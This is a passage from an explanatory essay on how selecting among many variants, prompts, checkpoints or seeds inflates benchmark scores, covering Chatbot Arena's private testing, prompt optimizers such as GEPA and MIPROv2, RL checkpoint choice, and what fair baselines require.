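Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the operators that they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the confidence intervals, roughly 20 points in each direction, overlapped, and chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. But chance alone is enough to cause the winner's curse. A developer who published only the higher score would have gained a few places on the leaderboard without improving the model.

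Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues consider this the more realistic test, since developers usually have several promising versions to choose from. The test doesn't show how much of the 38-point gap was inflation, because the versions may have differed in quality.

A developer with more variants also collects more of the visitors' prompts and can train on them, which is a different advantage from choosing the best score. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

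#### Fresh votes and the later rules

The operators' best argument is that Chatbot Arena keeps collecting votes, unlike the fixed set of 200 word problems. Votes cast after a developer has chosen its variant did not influence that choice, so they provide a held-out score. If the earlier votes remain in the calculation, the inflation is largest at launch and then falls roughly in proportion to their share of the total. An equal number of new votes would halve it, and nine times as many would reduce it to a tenth.

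Singh and colleagues said that the testing policy was undisclosed and that only some developers knew they could enter many variants. LMArena pointed to its March 2024 rules and said that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had capacity for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025. It also promised to state explicitly that multiple variants were allowed, so the published rules were presumably somewhat unclear. Even if every developer had the same permission, their scores wouldn't be equally inflated if one tested 27 variants and another tested one.

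New votes can correct a released model's score only if they are votes on that same model. Meta's experimental Llama 4 entry on the leaderboard was not the version it released publicly. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They also added the released version to the leaderboard and said they would update their policies.

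Singh and colleagues had recommended that LMArena publish the score of every variant, forbid withdrawals and cap the number of variants, for example at three per developer at a time. LMArena initially planned a milder change. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the site would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes.

The rule in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, applies more widely. If a model was tested anonymously before release, the site marks its score as "preliminary" until the model has collected enough fresh votes, though the policy gives no fixed number. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the version in force in October 2026, keeps this rule. Developers may still test and withdraw several variants, and they still receive the results privately.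 Visitors to the leaderboard can now see which scores are waiting for fresh votes, but developers don't have to disclose how many variants they tried.

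## How large is the inflation when prompts, settings and checkpoints are tuned?

Measuring inflation takes many held-out items, because a small set would make the estimate noisy. Hu and Tang studied several kinds of automatic prompt tuning with 600 held-out items per task, which gave a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points for the difference between two instructions.

### A model that rewrites its own instruction

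In Hu and Tang's main experiments, small models from Alibaba's Qwen family tried to improve their own instructions. Each run began with a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." In every generation, the model read its current instruction and four items it had got wrong, then wrote four new versions. The system scored all four on the validation set and replaced the current instruction if the best new version scored higher. Hu and Tang call this rule greedy acceptance. Each run lasted 20 generations and used the same validation items throughout, so it could compare up to 80 rewrites on them.

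The three tasks were TREC, Banking77 and GSM8K. In TREC, the model sorts questions into 50 categories by the type of answer they seek, such as a date or a person. In Banking77, it matches each message from a bank customer to one of 77 intents. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems.

In a first, exploratory round, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on the held-out items, including the ones the loop rejected. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, especially on TREC. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the instruction they would have replaced, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite was 0.2 to 13.5 points worse. Hu and Tang also picked the best rewrite of each generation using only 16 items. On other items, it kept between 1% and 51% of its lead over the generation's average.

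These early runs were flawed because the model's examples of its own errors came from the validation set, so a larger set gave it more varied feedback as well as more accurate scores. For the main study, Hu and Tang took the errors from a separate pool of 256 items, drew new held-out items and wrote down their hypotheses before the first run. They ran each condition with eight random seeds. The table shows the results for greedy acceptance with 16, 64 and 256 validation items.

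| Model and task | Inflation of the final instruction (16 / 64 / 256 items) | Held-out gain over the starting instruction (16 / 64 / 256 items) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, TREC | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 points | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 points |
| 7B model, TREC | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 |
| 1.5B model, Banking77 | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 |
| 1.5B model, GSM8K | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 |

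The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 validation items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. This inflation was statistically significant in every row except Banking77 (p = 0.058). On Banking77 with 16 items, the score that guided the loop rose by 12.5 points over the run, while held-out accuracy ended 0.6 points below where it started.

Larger validation sets also led to better instructions on TREC. Going from 16 to 256 items raised the 1.5B model's real gain by 10.5 points and the 7B model's by 6.4. On GSM8K there was no reliable improvement, and no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points. More validation items make it easier to identify good candidates, but this can't help much if the search rarely produces any.

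With 16 items, the inflation, measured relative to the starting instruction's own error, averaged 7.6 points over the first three generations, 11.8 over the next seven and 13.6 over the last ten. A team that stops after a few rounds of rewriting therefore still gets more than half the inflation seen in the last ten generations.

### Would a stricter rule help?

If most rewrites are harmful and 16 items can't tell them apart, the obvious remedy is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. Hu and Tang tried three ways of doing this with 16 and 64 items:

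- McNemar's test considers only the items on which the old and new instructions give different results. The loop accepts the new one only if it wins significantly more of them.
- Select-then-confirm picks the best rewrite on half of the validation items and accepts it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half.
- The "Bayes gate" uses a pilot run to estimate how good rewrites usually are, and shrinks each measured gain accordingly.

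None of the alternative rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, runs ended an average of 2.1 points lower with the Bayes gate than with greedy acceptance and 1.6 points lower with select-then-confirm, though neither difference was statistically significant. McNemar's test was much too strict for so few items. On TREC with the 1.5B model, it accepted two changes in eight runs, compared with 22 for the greedy rule, and gave up 7.4 points of real gain.

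This is surprising because the stricter rules worked on single decisions. When Hu and Tang drew 16 fresh items for each decision, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, and the Bayes gate did 0.77 points better. The most likely explanation is that reused items inflate the current instruction's score, as with any over-selected baseline, so the greedy rule is already stricter than it looks because a new instruction has to beat that inflated score.

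One small experiment fits this explanation. Hu and Tang drew a new validation set of 64 TREC items for every generation, which removes the current instruction's unfair advantage. The loop then accepted twice as many changes and ended with a smaller real gain, 14.4 points instead of 21.3. The experiment had only three runs per condition and used the flawed feedback design, so I would not put much weight on the exact numbers.

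### GEPA and MIPROv2

Many teams use a ready-made prompt optimizer instead of writing such a loop themselves. Hu and Tang tested two, GEPA and MIPROv2, as implemented in DSPy, a library for building programs out of language model calls.

GEPA keeps a pool of prompts. It runs one of them on a few training items and gives the failures to a second model, which writes a revised prompt. GEPA tests the revision on a small training batch and scores it on the whole validation set only if it looks promising. It returns the prompt with the highest validation score. MIPROv2 has a model write a fixed list of instructions at the start. It scores them on the validation set over a series of trials, using earlier results to choose what to try next, and also returns the best.

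In both cases, the winner's validation score is the score used to select it. Hu and Tang ran each optimizer with a current 4-billion-parameter Qwen model doing the tasks and a 27-billion-parameter one writing the prompts, and used five seeds per condition. They also restarted GEPA and their own rewriting loop from an instruction that an earlier run had tuned. The table compares the gain on the validation items with the gain on the 600 held-out items.

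| Search | Task | 16 validation items: measured gain / held-out gain | 256 validation items: measured gain / held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, one-sentence start | TREC | 38.8 / 19.2 points | 15.9 / 18.9 points |
| | Banking77 | 18.8 / 1.2 | 2.9 / 1.2 |
| | GSM8K | 6.2 / −0.9 | 1.0 / −0.4 |
| GEPA, tuned start | TREC | 25.0 / 1.6 | 3.0 / 0.8 |
| | Banking77 | 25.0 / 4.1 | 3.7 / 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, one-sentence start | TREC | 11.2 / 5.8 | 12.1 / 11.4 |
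| | Banking77 | 5.0 / −1.6 | 2.5 / 0.1 |
| Rewriting loop, tuned start | TREC | 14.8 / −1.5 | 6.0 / 4.6 |
| | Banking77 | 11.7 / 0.2 | 3.6 / 2.0 |

With 16 validation items, the validation score that GEPA uses internally rose by 38.8 points on TREC, while the real gain was 19.2. The original GEPA paper measured its gains on separate test sets, so this inflation doesn't cast doubt on them. But a user who runs the optimizer and reports the rise in validation score can overstate the gain.

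For GEPA, the comparison between 16 and 256 items is partly confounded by the number of prompts it found. Hu and Tang gave every one-sentence run in the table 1,000 metric calls, each of which scores a prompt on one item. A full validation pass uses 16 calls with the smaller set and 256 with the larger, so the runs with 256 items had found only three prompts when the budget ran out. The larger set therefore reduced the overstatement partly by making each score more accurate and partly by leaving GEPA fewer prompts to choose from. GEPA's real gains were about the same with both set sizes.

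MIPROv2 gives a cleaner test because it chose from almost the same list of instructions with 16 items as with 256. On TREC, the real gain was 11.4 points with 256 items and 5.8 with 16, and the larger set did better in all five seeds. In three of the ten runs with 16 items, six to nine candidates tied for the best score. When candidates tie, MIPROv2 keeps the first, which in those runs was the unedited starting prompt.

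The MIPROv2 runs also show that a gain can be overstated even when the final score is about right. On TREC with 16 items, the winning prompt's validation score was only 0.2 points too high on average, but its gain over the starting prompt was overstated by 5.5 points. This happened because the starting prompt's score on the same items was too low on average, with errors ranging from 30 points too low to 7 points too high.

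The results for the rewriting loop with a tuned start are somewhat tentative, because Hu and Tang planned four seeds, saw the results and then added four more. They therefore call the combined significance tests exploratory, though the two batches gave similar results.

### Checking a search with 64 fresh items

Few teams can set aside 600 items, so Hu and Tang asked how well a small audit set would do. They scored only two instructions, the starting one and the current one after 19 generations, on 64 items not used for selection. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a 20-generation loop with 16 validation items uses to score its candidates.

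Across 151 runs with 16 validation items, the loop's own scores overstated its gain by 10.8 points on average, and the typical (root-mean-square) error was 15.5 points. The audit cost little, removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points, but that is still almost as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points. A single audit of this size can expose a fictitious gain of 25 points, but it can't tell a real gain of 4 points from none.

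The remaining error is ordinary sampling error, so it shrinks with the square root of the number of items. It was 10.7 points with 16 audit items, 7.7 with 32 and 4.4 with 128. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred audit items.

They also tried correcting the reported gain without any new items, by shrinking each accepted improvement according to its noise, as estimated from the loop's own logs. This removed most of the bias on average, but the correction was too large on TREC and too small on the other two tasks. The typical error was still 10.7 points, and estimating the gain on sixteen fresh items was just as accurate.

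### Smaller studies

Other researchers have found gaps in the same direction, with less data. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026), GPT-5 revised prompts for two smaller OpenAI models on five benchmarks, in at most three rounds. Seventeen runs ended with an edited prompt, and these prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation sets of roughly 14 to 32 items and 5.2 points on test sets of 30 to 66.

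The 2.7-point difference reflects more than picking the best score, because GPT-5 also saw the validation items as feedback, and eight of the seventeen runs returned the last prompt instead of the highest-scoring one. Excluding the MMLU runs, the gap was about 6 points in the five runs that kept the best-scoring prompt and about 7 in the two that kept the last. Seven runs are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that feedback mattered at least as much as selection. Feedback can inflate scores by more than this. In a separate experiment, Mitra and Mahmud deliberately showed the optimizer the test items, and accuracy on them was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when the items were withheld.

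Prompts that tie on a small validation set can score differently on held-out items. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, prompted to act as a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, debated whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. Ji used a GEPA-style search to rewrite their prompts in different orders. Two of the resulting versions each got 16 of 24 development items right, but on 120 held-out items, one scored 59.2% and the other 50.8%.

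A difference of 8.3 points is only two items out of 24, so the tie isn't surprising. Chance probably widened the gap, since these were the best and worst of seven versions on the held-out items. The original prompts got 15 of the 24 right, so both rewrites appeared to gain 4.2 points. On the held-out items, one gained 5.8 points and the other lost 2.5.

Ji's result was again open to selection bias, because the version that scored 59.2% was the best of seven on those 120 items. Its gain over the original prompts looked significant before correcting for the seven attempts (p = 0.016) but not after (p = 0.11). On a second set of 120 items it gained 5.0 points, so most of the improvement seems to have carried over. However, rerunning the original prompts could change their score by about 3.3 points, so the size of the gain is still uncertain.

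*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Prompts tuned on 30 hard word problems with Singh's own version of GEPA scored 34.0% on 50 test problems, while the unedited prompt scored 62.4%. Singh attributes the drop to overfitting to the 30 problems. I treat this as weak evidence because the unedited prompt scored only about 33% on the training problems. A 29-point gap between two samples of the same kind of problem is unlikely to be chance, so the training and test scores probably weren't comparable. Hu and Tang's GEPA runs show no loss close to this size, even with 16 validation items.

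### Checkpoints from reinforcement learning

Researchers who train models have to choose a checkpoint as well as a prompt, and reinforcement learning makes the checkpoint harder to choose. At each step, the model writes several answers to a batch of problems, a program checks them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the successful answers more likely. Accuracy on new problems can rise and fall during training, so the last checkpoint isn't necessarily the best.

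Researchers may be tempted to keep the checkpoint that scores best on the benchmark in the paper's main table. For mathematics, that benchmark is often a single year of AIME, which has 30 problems worth 3.3 points each. At a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error on 30 problems is 9.1 points. Suppose a run yields ten equally good checkpoints and, as in the earlier examples, 30% of the error variance is specific to each checkpoint. The best of the ten will then score about 7.7 points too high on average, which is more than two problems.

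Decoding settings multiply the candidates. If the team also tries four temperatures for each checkpoint, it has 40 combinations, and the expected inflation rises to as much as 10.8 points. (It will probably be somewhat less, because the same checkpoint at two temperatures makes similar mistakes.)

Choosing the best of several random seeds can also inflate a score. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues found that scores on small mathematics benchmarks varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Many papers at the time reported one run per benchmark. When the researchers evaluated published models under the same conditions, many gains from reinforcement learning were much smaller than the original papers had claimed. If the standard deviation is 5 points, a team that runs one unchanged model five times and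 reports the best run can expect to inflate the model's score by 5.8 points.

Averaging many answers per problem, which is now common, removes most of this randomness. A checkpoint can still happen to suit these particular 30 problems, because all the answers are to the same problems. Pooling problems from several competitions helps reduce this effect.

*Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (Wang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does both. It draws 12 answers for each of 150 problems from five competitions, and mainly reports how many problems the model solves at least once. Its method, which gives the model the beginning of a correct solution when all the model's own attempts fail, came first overall with both of the models trained. It led the runner-up by one problem with the smaller model and by four with the larger. The rankings varied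 a good deal between competitions. With the smaller model, the method solved three more problems than the runner-up on one competition and three fewer than ordinary reinforcement learning on another.

For comparison, choosing the best of ten equally good checkpoints by their total on 150 problems would add about 3.4 points, or about five problems, under the same assumptions as before. This estimate doesn't imply that these researchers chose their checkpoints this way. But because selection could add this much, a reader of any close comparison on these benchmarks needs to know how each side's checkpoint was chosen.

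### Choosing on other data

The alternative is to choose using data that won't appear in the results. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of doing this in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*. They trained three models of about a billion parameters or less, saved ten checkpoints from each run, and tested the chosen checkpoints on four mathematics benchmarks that weren't used to choose them.

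For the models trained on GSM8K, keeping the checkpoint with the best validation score gave an average accuracy of 18.4% across all models and benchmarks. Keeping the last checkpoint gave 18.5%, and choosing by the average reward during training gave 18.0%. So selecting on a separate validation set avoided inflating the reported scores, but it didn't yield better checkpoints than keeping the last one. One reason may be that the validation problems resembled GSM8K, while the benchmarks were mostly much harder.

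Individual results varied widely. For one model, the checkpoints chosen on the validation set averaged 52.5% on the AMC 2023 competition, against 47.5% for the last checkpoints. But the standard deviation across the three training runs was 13.9 points, so the 5-point difference is only weak evidence that choosing checkpoints this way improved the score.

Nguyen and colleagues' own rule did slightly better, at 19.2%. It selects the checkpoint that earned the highest reward on the training problems the model was least certain about. They determined the percentage of problems that count as uncertain empirically for each model. If the benchmarks influenced that setting, their rule would have an advantage over the last checkpoint, which has nothing to tune, and this could matter because the lead is only 0.7 points.

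Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, avoided the question by choosing such a setting in advance. They trained models to understand implied meanings, using a model's confidence in its own grading to decide which answers to learn from. Before running the benchmarks, they set the confidence threshold with the help of 100 answers that two of them had labelled, and they used the same threshold for all four models. Their closest baseline was a version of the same training procedure without the new kind of reasoning. The threshold therefore couldn't favour the new method or the baseline by being fitted to the benchmarks.

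Ji, by contrast, chose among seven versions using their scores on the reported items. Only the new prompts gained from this, since there was just one original set to compare them with. Ji disclosed the number of alternatives and ran a second test, so readers can allow for the advantage. If the other six scores had been left out, the result would have looked like an ordinary held-out gain.

### What makes the inflation larger or smaller

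The number of items has the clearest effect. If candidates are equally good, using sixteen times as many items should cut the inflation to a quarter. The inflation fell from 19.6 points to 4.9 on GSM8K, as expected, and to about a twelfth of its original size on TREC. We expect a faster drop when real differences between candidates are large compared with the error in their scores. GSM8K scores were noisy, since rerunning the same starting instruction could change the result on almost 10% of the problems. The inflation with 256 items is uncertain by about a point, so these ratios are approximate.

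Inflation grows with the number of candidates, as the best-of-K formula predicts, but in real searches it can exceed the prediction. When Hu and Tang let GEPA continue to 2,250 metric calls with 16 TREC items, its pool grew to 91 prompts and its gain was inflated by 26.5 points, compared with a predicted 14.1. Where GEPA's inflation was large, it was generally between 1.1 and 1.9 times the predicted value. The formula treats the prompts as a random collection, whereas GEPA builds new prompts from those that already did well on the same validation items.

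Chance inflates the best validation score less when the candidate prompts are similar. In Mitra and Mahmud's runs, the final prompt changed the result on 6% to 35% of the test items. On a validation set of 25 items, the difference between two equally good prompts would have a standard error of about 5 points if their results differed on 6% of items, and about 12 points if they differed on 35%. A team that rewrites its whole prompt therefore needs more validation items than one that adjusts a sentence, even if both try the same number of versions.

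Finally, the inflation depends on how much room the score has to rise. A model that already solves 95% of the problems can't have its score inflated by more than 5 points, which is why GEPA's numbers on GSM8K look modest. Inflation is worst when the prompt is already well tuned but the model still makes many mistakes, because the score can rise a lot by luck and only a little through real improvement. When GEPA started from a one-sentence instruction on TREC, about half of the measured gain with 16 items was real. When it started from its own best prompt, the measured gain was 25 points, of which less than 2 were real.

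## What must a fair comparison give equally to the method and its baselines?

Equal access means every compared method gets the same labelled data, feedback and search budget for tuning. Giving each method sixteen tries only roughly meets this rule. The team with the 200 word problems could try sixteen restating prompts and sixteen plain instructions and still favour its own method. It might read the wrong answers only when rewriting its restating prompts, let those prompts use three times as many tokens, or spend a week on them and an afternoon on the plain instructions. A fair comparison has to consider labelled examples, feedback, evaluations, compute, search space and human effort.

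### Labelled examples

GPT-3, released in 2020, made few-shot learning popular. The model could attempt a new task after reading a handful of worked examples in its prompt, with no training on that task. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected that researchers had also used large labelled validation sets to choose prompt wording and other settings. OpenAI described its image model CLIP as "zero-shot", meaning that it needed no examples, even though it had tuned CLIP's prompts on the 1.28 million labelled training images of ImageNet, a standard image benchmark.

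Perez and colleagues tested how well researchers could choose a prompt using only a few examples. In their main experiment, language models completed factual sentences such as "The birthplace of Dante was". It covered 41 kinds of fact, with five labelled examples and about twelve candidate prompts for each. They tested nine models, ranging from 82 million to 175 billion parameters.

One way of choosing was cross-validation. The researchers put four of the five examples in the prompt, measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer for the fifth, and repeated this with each example left out in turn. They also tried a related criterion, minimum description length, which is based on how well the model predicts each example from the ones before it.

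Prompts chosen in these ways were, on average, 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the prompts that did best on held-out examples. They closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. With the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random guess. Increasing the number of examples to 40 did not consistently improve results in the models tested, which had up to 6.7 billion parameters.

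Some of this shortfall is probably due to the winner's curse. Perez and colleagues seem to have identified the best prompt for each kind of fact using the same 120 test examples they used to report its accuracy. If the prompts' true accuracies had a standard deviation of about 8 points, the best-of-K formula would give an inflation of one or two points, so most of the shortfall would remain.

Perez and colleagues also examined ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks. ADAPET trains a model on 32 examples per task, but its designers had used validation data to choose several settings, including when to stop training and how many words to hide from the model during training. Its published average score was 77.3, compared with 76.8 for iPET and 74.1 for PET, two earlier methods. When Perez and colleagues chose those two settings by cross-validation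 on the 32 examples, ADAPET's average fell to 73.0, below both earlier methods.

The score dropped 4 points partly because the settings were worse and partly because the higher score came from the same validation items used to choose its settings. Perez and colleagues didn't put PET and iPET through the same procedure, so the new numbers don't show which of the three methods is best with equal data.

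One proposal is to count every label that influenced any choice. A team with 32 training examples and 500 validation examples has 532 labelled examples, and its baselines should have 532 too. One of those baselines should be ordinary training on most of those examples. Otherwise, a method can get credit for learning from very little data when its designers used a lot.

### Feedback

The same labels can provide very different amounts of information. A validation score of 64% lets a search rank a prompt, while the list of wrong answers also suggests how to fix it. Wang and colleagues controlled for this in their study of harness evolution by testing every method with and without access to the tasks' automatic tests. They compared four ways of using the budget of five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1:

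- **Parallel sampling** runs the original harness five times independently.
- **Sequential refinement** keeps the original harness, but the agent sees a summary of its previous attempt before each new one.
- **Harness evolution** revises a single harness for all the tasks after each round.
- **Harness scaling** revises the harness separately for each task.

Without the tests, the agent had to choose among its parallel answers itself or submit its last attempt. With the tests, it learned whether each attempt had passed, and the task counted as solved if any of the five passed. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

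| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Access to the tests made more difference than the choice of method. If we compare harness evolution with tests to parallel sampling without them, harness evolution seems to win by 6.7 points. When both methods have the same access, harness evolution loses by 4.9 points without tests and by 3.0 with them. We can conclude little from the smaller differences in the table, because Wang and colleagues averaged only two runs per result. The same setup, a single attempt by GPT-5.4 mini with the original harness, solved 59.4% of tasks in one set of experiments and 56.9% in the other.

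Revising a harness with feedback from the tasks used in the final score can also make it look better than it is. On the tasks that had guided its revisions, a single attempt with the evolved harness solved 69.7%, about 2 points more than the original. The gain disappeared on the 34 held-out tasks, where both harnesses averaged 63.2%. The evolved harness did 1.2 points better with Claude Opus 4.6, the same with GPT-5.4 and 1.4 points worse with GPT-5.4 mini. Doubling the budget to ten rounds with Claude Opus 4.6 didn't help either (63.0% against 63.3%).

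Suppose two runs of the same harness disagree on a fifth of the held-out tasks. With 34 tasks and two runs, this randomness alone gives the average difference across the three models a standard error of about 3 points, so a real gain of 5 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

In long games, adapting the harness did improve scores over a baseline that received the same feedback, sequential refinement with a fixed harness. On ARC-AGI-3, harness scaling raised GPT-5.6 Terra's average score from 21.1 to 38.2, a relative gain of about 80%, and Claude Opus 4.8 had a similar relative gain. On five games and simulators from EdgeBench, the average rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

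Wang and colleagues suggest that these games leave more room for improvement than Terminal-Bench and give much more detailed feedback. An agent can also write a tool early in a game and keep using it. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about 11 tools per game and ran them about 130 times. The researchers adapted the harness to each game and scored it on that same game, so these results don't show that a harness adapted to one game would help on another.

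### Evaluations

A search budget can count either candidates or evaluations, where an evaluation is one candidate run on one item. In Hu and Tang's GEPA runs, the same number of evaluations covered far fewer prompts with the larger validation set. A search that rejects weak prompts after a few items can also test many more candidates for the same number of evaluations. Counting evaluations is usually better, because each one costs money and reveals something about the labelled items.

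If the proposed method gets more evaluations, the baseline will be under-tuned, which fresh test data can't correct.

Failed runs should count as well. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks, giving each agent 12 hours and eight GPUs per run. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro finished without saving a model that the researchers could score, they repeated the whole run. Gemini needed a second run on four benchmarks, a third on two and a fifth on one, so a user limited to a single 12-hour run would have had no usable model on those seven. The researchers acknowledge that repeating runs probably inflates Gemini's average, since its failures don't count against it.

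### Tokens and compute

Two candidates can use the same number of evaluations but very different amounts of compute. If restating a word problem triples the length of the model's answer, a fair baseline could solve each problem three times and take a majority vote. Otherwise, the benefit of the extra compute will look like a benefit of restating.

The unit used to compare optimizers can determine which one wins. Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimizers for language models, points out that researchers can compare them by training tokens, update steps, elapsed time or memory, and that these measures can disagree. Wen and colleagues, for example, compared optimizers by tokens. Some of the fastest alternatives to AdamW need additional matrix calculations, which lengthen each step by up to 10% in a good implementation. A method that needs 1.1 times fewer tokens but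 takes 10% longer per step saves no time.

The ARC-AGI-3 comparison has a similar gap. Both methods could make up to 2,000 moves in each game, but writing a tool, running it or thinking about the next move didn't count towards that limit. An agent that could revise its whole harness may therefore have used more tokens than the baseline. Wang and colleagues also didn't count the resources used to revise the harness on Terminal-Bench, arguing that revisions use very few and that counting them would only strengthen the case against harness evolution. That second argument doesn't apply to the games, where the revised harness beat the baseline. EdgeBench gives a cleaner comparison because its limit was 12 hours of elapsed time. The gains there were much smaller (13% and 8.5%).

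Researchers should report the compute used to tune a method separately from the compute needed to run it. When Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 written advice on doing research, the model improved several image-analysis systems by combining multiple networks or using larger ones. Some of the new systems took more than ten times as long to run as the originals. A fair comparison would allow the baseline the same increase in running time.

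### Search space

Every method also needs a range of settings that includes good ones. The best evidence comes from optimizers, because researchers have repeated many optimizer comparisons with better tuning. Many of the papers that claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW kept settings such as the learning rate the same for every optimizer, or used an AdamW recipe borrowed from GPT-3.

Using identical settings can be very unfair. Weight decay, for instance, controls how strongly training pulls the model's weights towards zero. Wen and colleagues found that the best value was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. Any value that suits one will handicap the other. They therefore tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately, in three phases:

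1. They listed possible values for every setting of each optimizer and varied one setting at a time. They kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss (the model's average error in predicting text) by more than 0.003, and continued until no single change helped. They repeated this for six combinations of model size and amount of training data.
2. They identified the settings whose best values changed with scale, and tuned only those for six larger combinations.
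3. They fitted formulas to the results and used them to predict good settings for models with 1.2 billion parameters. A full search for AdamW at that size improved the loss by no more than 0.003 over the predicted settings.

To measure the speedup, they estimated how many tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss and divided that by the number the alternative had used. The largest speedup was 1.4, and it fell to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the advantage no longer improved results on other tasks. On ten benchmarks, the model trained with AdamW averaged 67.2% and the one trained with Muon, a leading alternative, averaged 67.0%.

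The paper that introduced the optimizer Soap supports the view that poor tuning caused most of the exaggeration. It searched for good AdamW settings separately, which few others did, and Wen and colleagues found that its claimed speedup of 1.4 times was the closest to their own measurements.

The choice of a single shared setting can reverse a ranking. In *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*, Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021) compared LARS, an optimizer designed for processing very many examples per update, with Nesterov momentum, a much older method. Both trained the same image classifier, with the learning rate raised gradually at the start. When the rate rose in a straight line, LARS won by 75.97% to 75.79% in median accuracy over 50 runs. When it followed a curve that started more slowly, Nesterov momentum won by 75.92% to 75.69% on the same measure. A paper that applied one schedule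 to both could therefore have favored either optimizer, depending on the schedule.

Carefully tuned comparisons can still disagree. In a large comparison by Semenov and colleagues, the optimizer Mars beat Muon, but Wen and colleagues found the opposite. Wen and colleagues attribute the conflict mainly to the number of tokens processed per update, which was much smaller in the other study's most thoroughly tuned experiments. Wen and colleagues also tuned some of Muon's settings more extensively. Both rankings could be right under the conditions each study tested.

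### Human effort

Human effort is the hardest item to equalise, because researchers rarely record it and usually know their own method best. Nado and colleagues found that the published LARS program contained several useful tricks unrelated to LARS itself. For example, it exempted certain parameters from a penalty on large weights, which was extremely important for both LARS and Nesterov momentum. A researcher who compared this program with a textbook version of Nesterov momentum would have credited LARS with improvements that came from its users' work on the rest of the program.

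Nado and colleagues tuned Nesterov momentum from scratch through a series of searches. Between searches, they revised the ranges of settings and borrowed tricks from the LARS program. The final version matched LARS's median accuracy of 75.97% and reached the 75.9% target in 34 of 50 runs, compared with 35 for LARS. They didn't claim that either optimizer was better, because a meaningful comparison would need "independent and equally intensive tuning efforts".

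An AI agent can apply roughly the same effort to a method and its baselines. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 improved the published models by an average of 10.4% over their original scores. The agent had access only to training and validation data, and a separate agent measured the results on test data, so selection didn't inflate these gains. But the gains may simply reflect better tuning of the old models, especially since the original papers had tuned only ten of the 20 models.

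Zhong and colleagues tested this on six of the benchmarks. They gave the same agent the same 12 hours and eight GPUs, but allowed it only to run standard searches over the existing hyperparameters, not to change the model's structure or loss function. The table compares the relative improvements.

| Benchmark | Unrestricted agent, mean of four runs | Hyperparameter search only |
|---|---|---|
| ATAT (astronomical events) | 0.5% | 0.2% |
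| DART-Eval (DNA) | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | 45.9% | 4.3% |
| PFDelta (power grids) | 47.9% | 4.6% |

Hyperparameter search accounts for almost half of the gain on DART-Eval and TIDMAD, and for about a tenth on the last three benchmarks. On ATAT, the gain is too small to divide up. The PFDelta average is unstable because the four runs improved the model by 64%, 65%, 33% and 29%, but even the worst run did far better than the search.

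This check shows that the agents did more than adjust hyperparameters, but it doesn't show that they had new scientific ideas. Most of the gain on Mars-Bench came from replacing an old image-recognition network with a stronger standard one, and someone responsible for the baseline might have done the same. Researchers therefore need to say which changes count as tuning the baseline and which turn it into a different method.

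### The same preparation for every model

When researchers compare whole models, much of the unequal tuning happened before the study began. One developer may have trained its model on thousands of grade-school word problems, and another on none. The first model will probably do better on GSM8K, even if neither has seen any of the benchmark's own problems and the second would learn the task faster.

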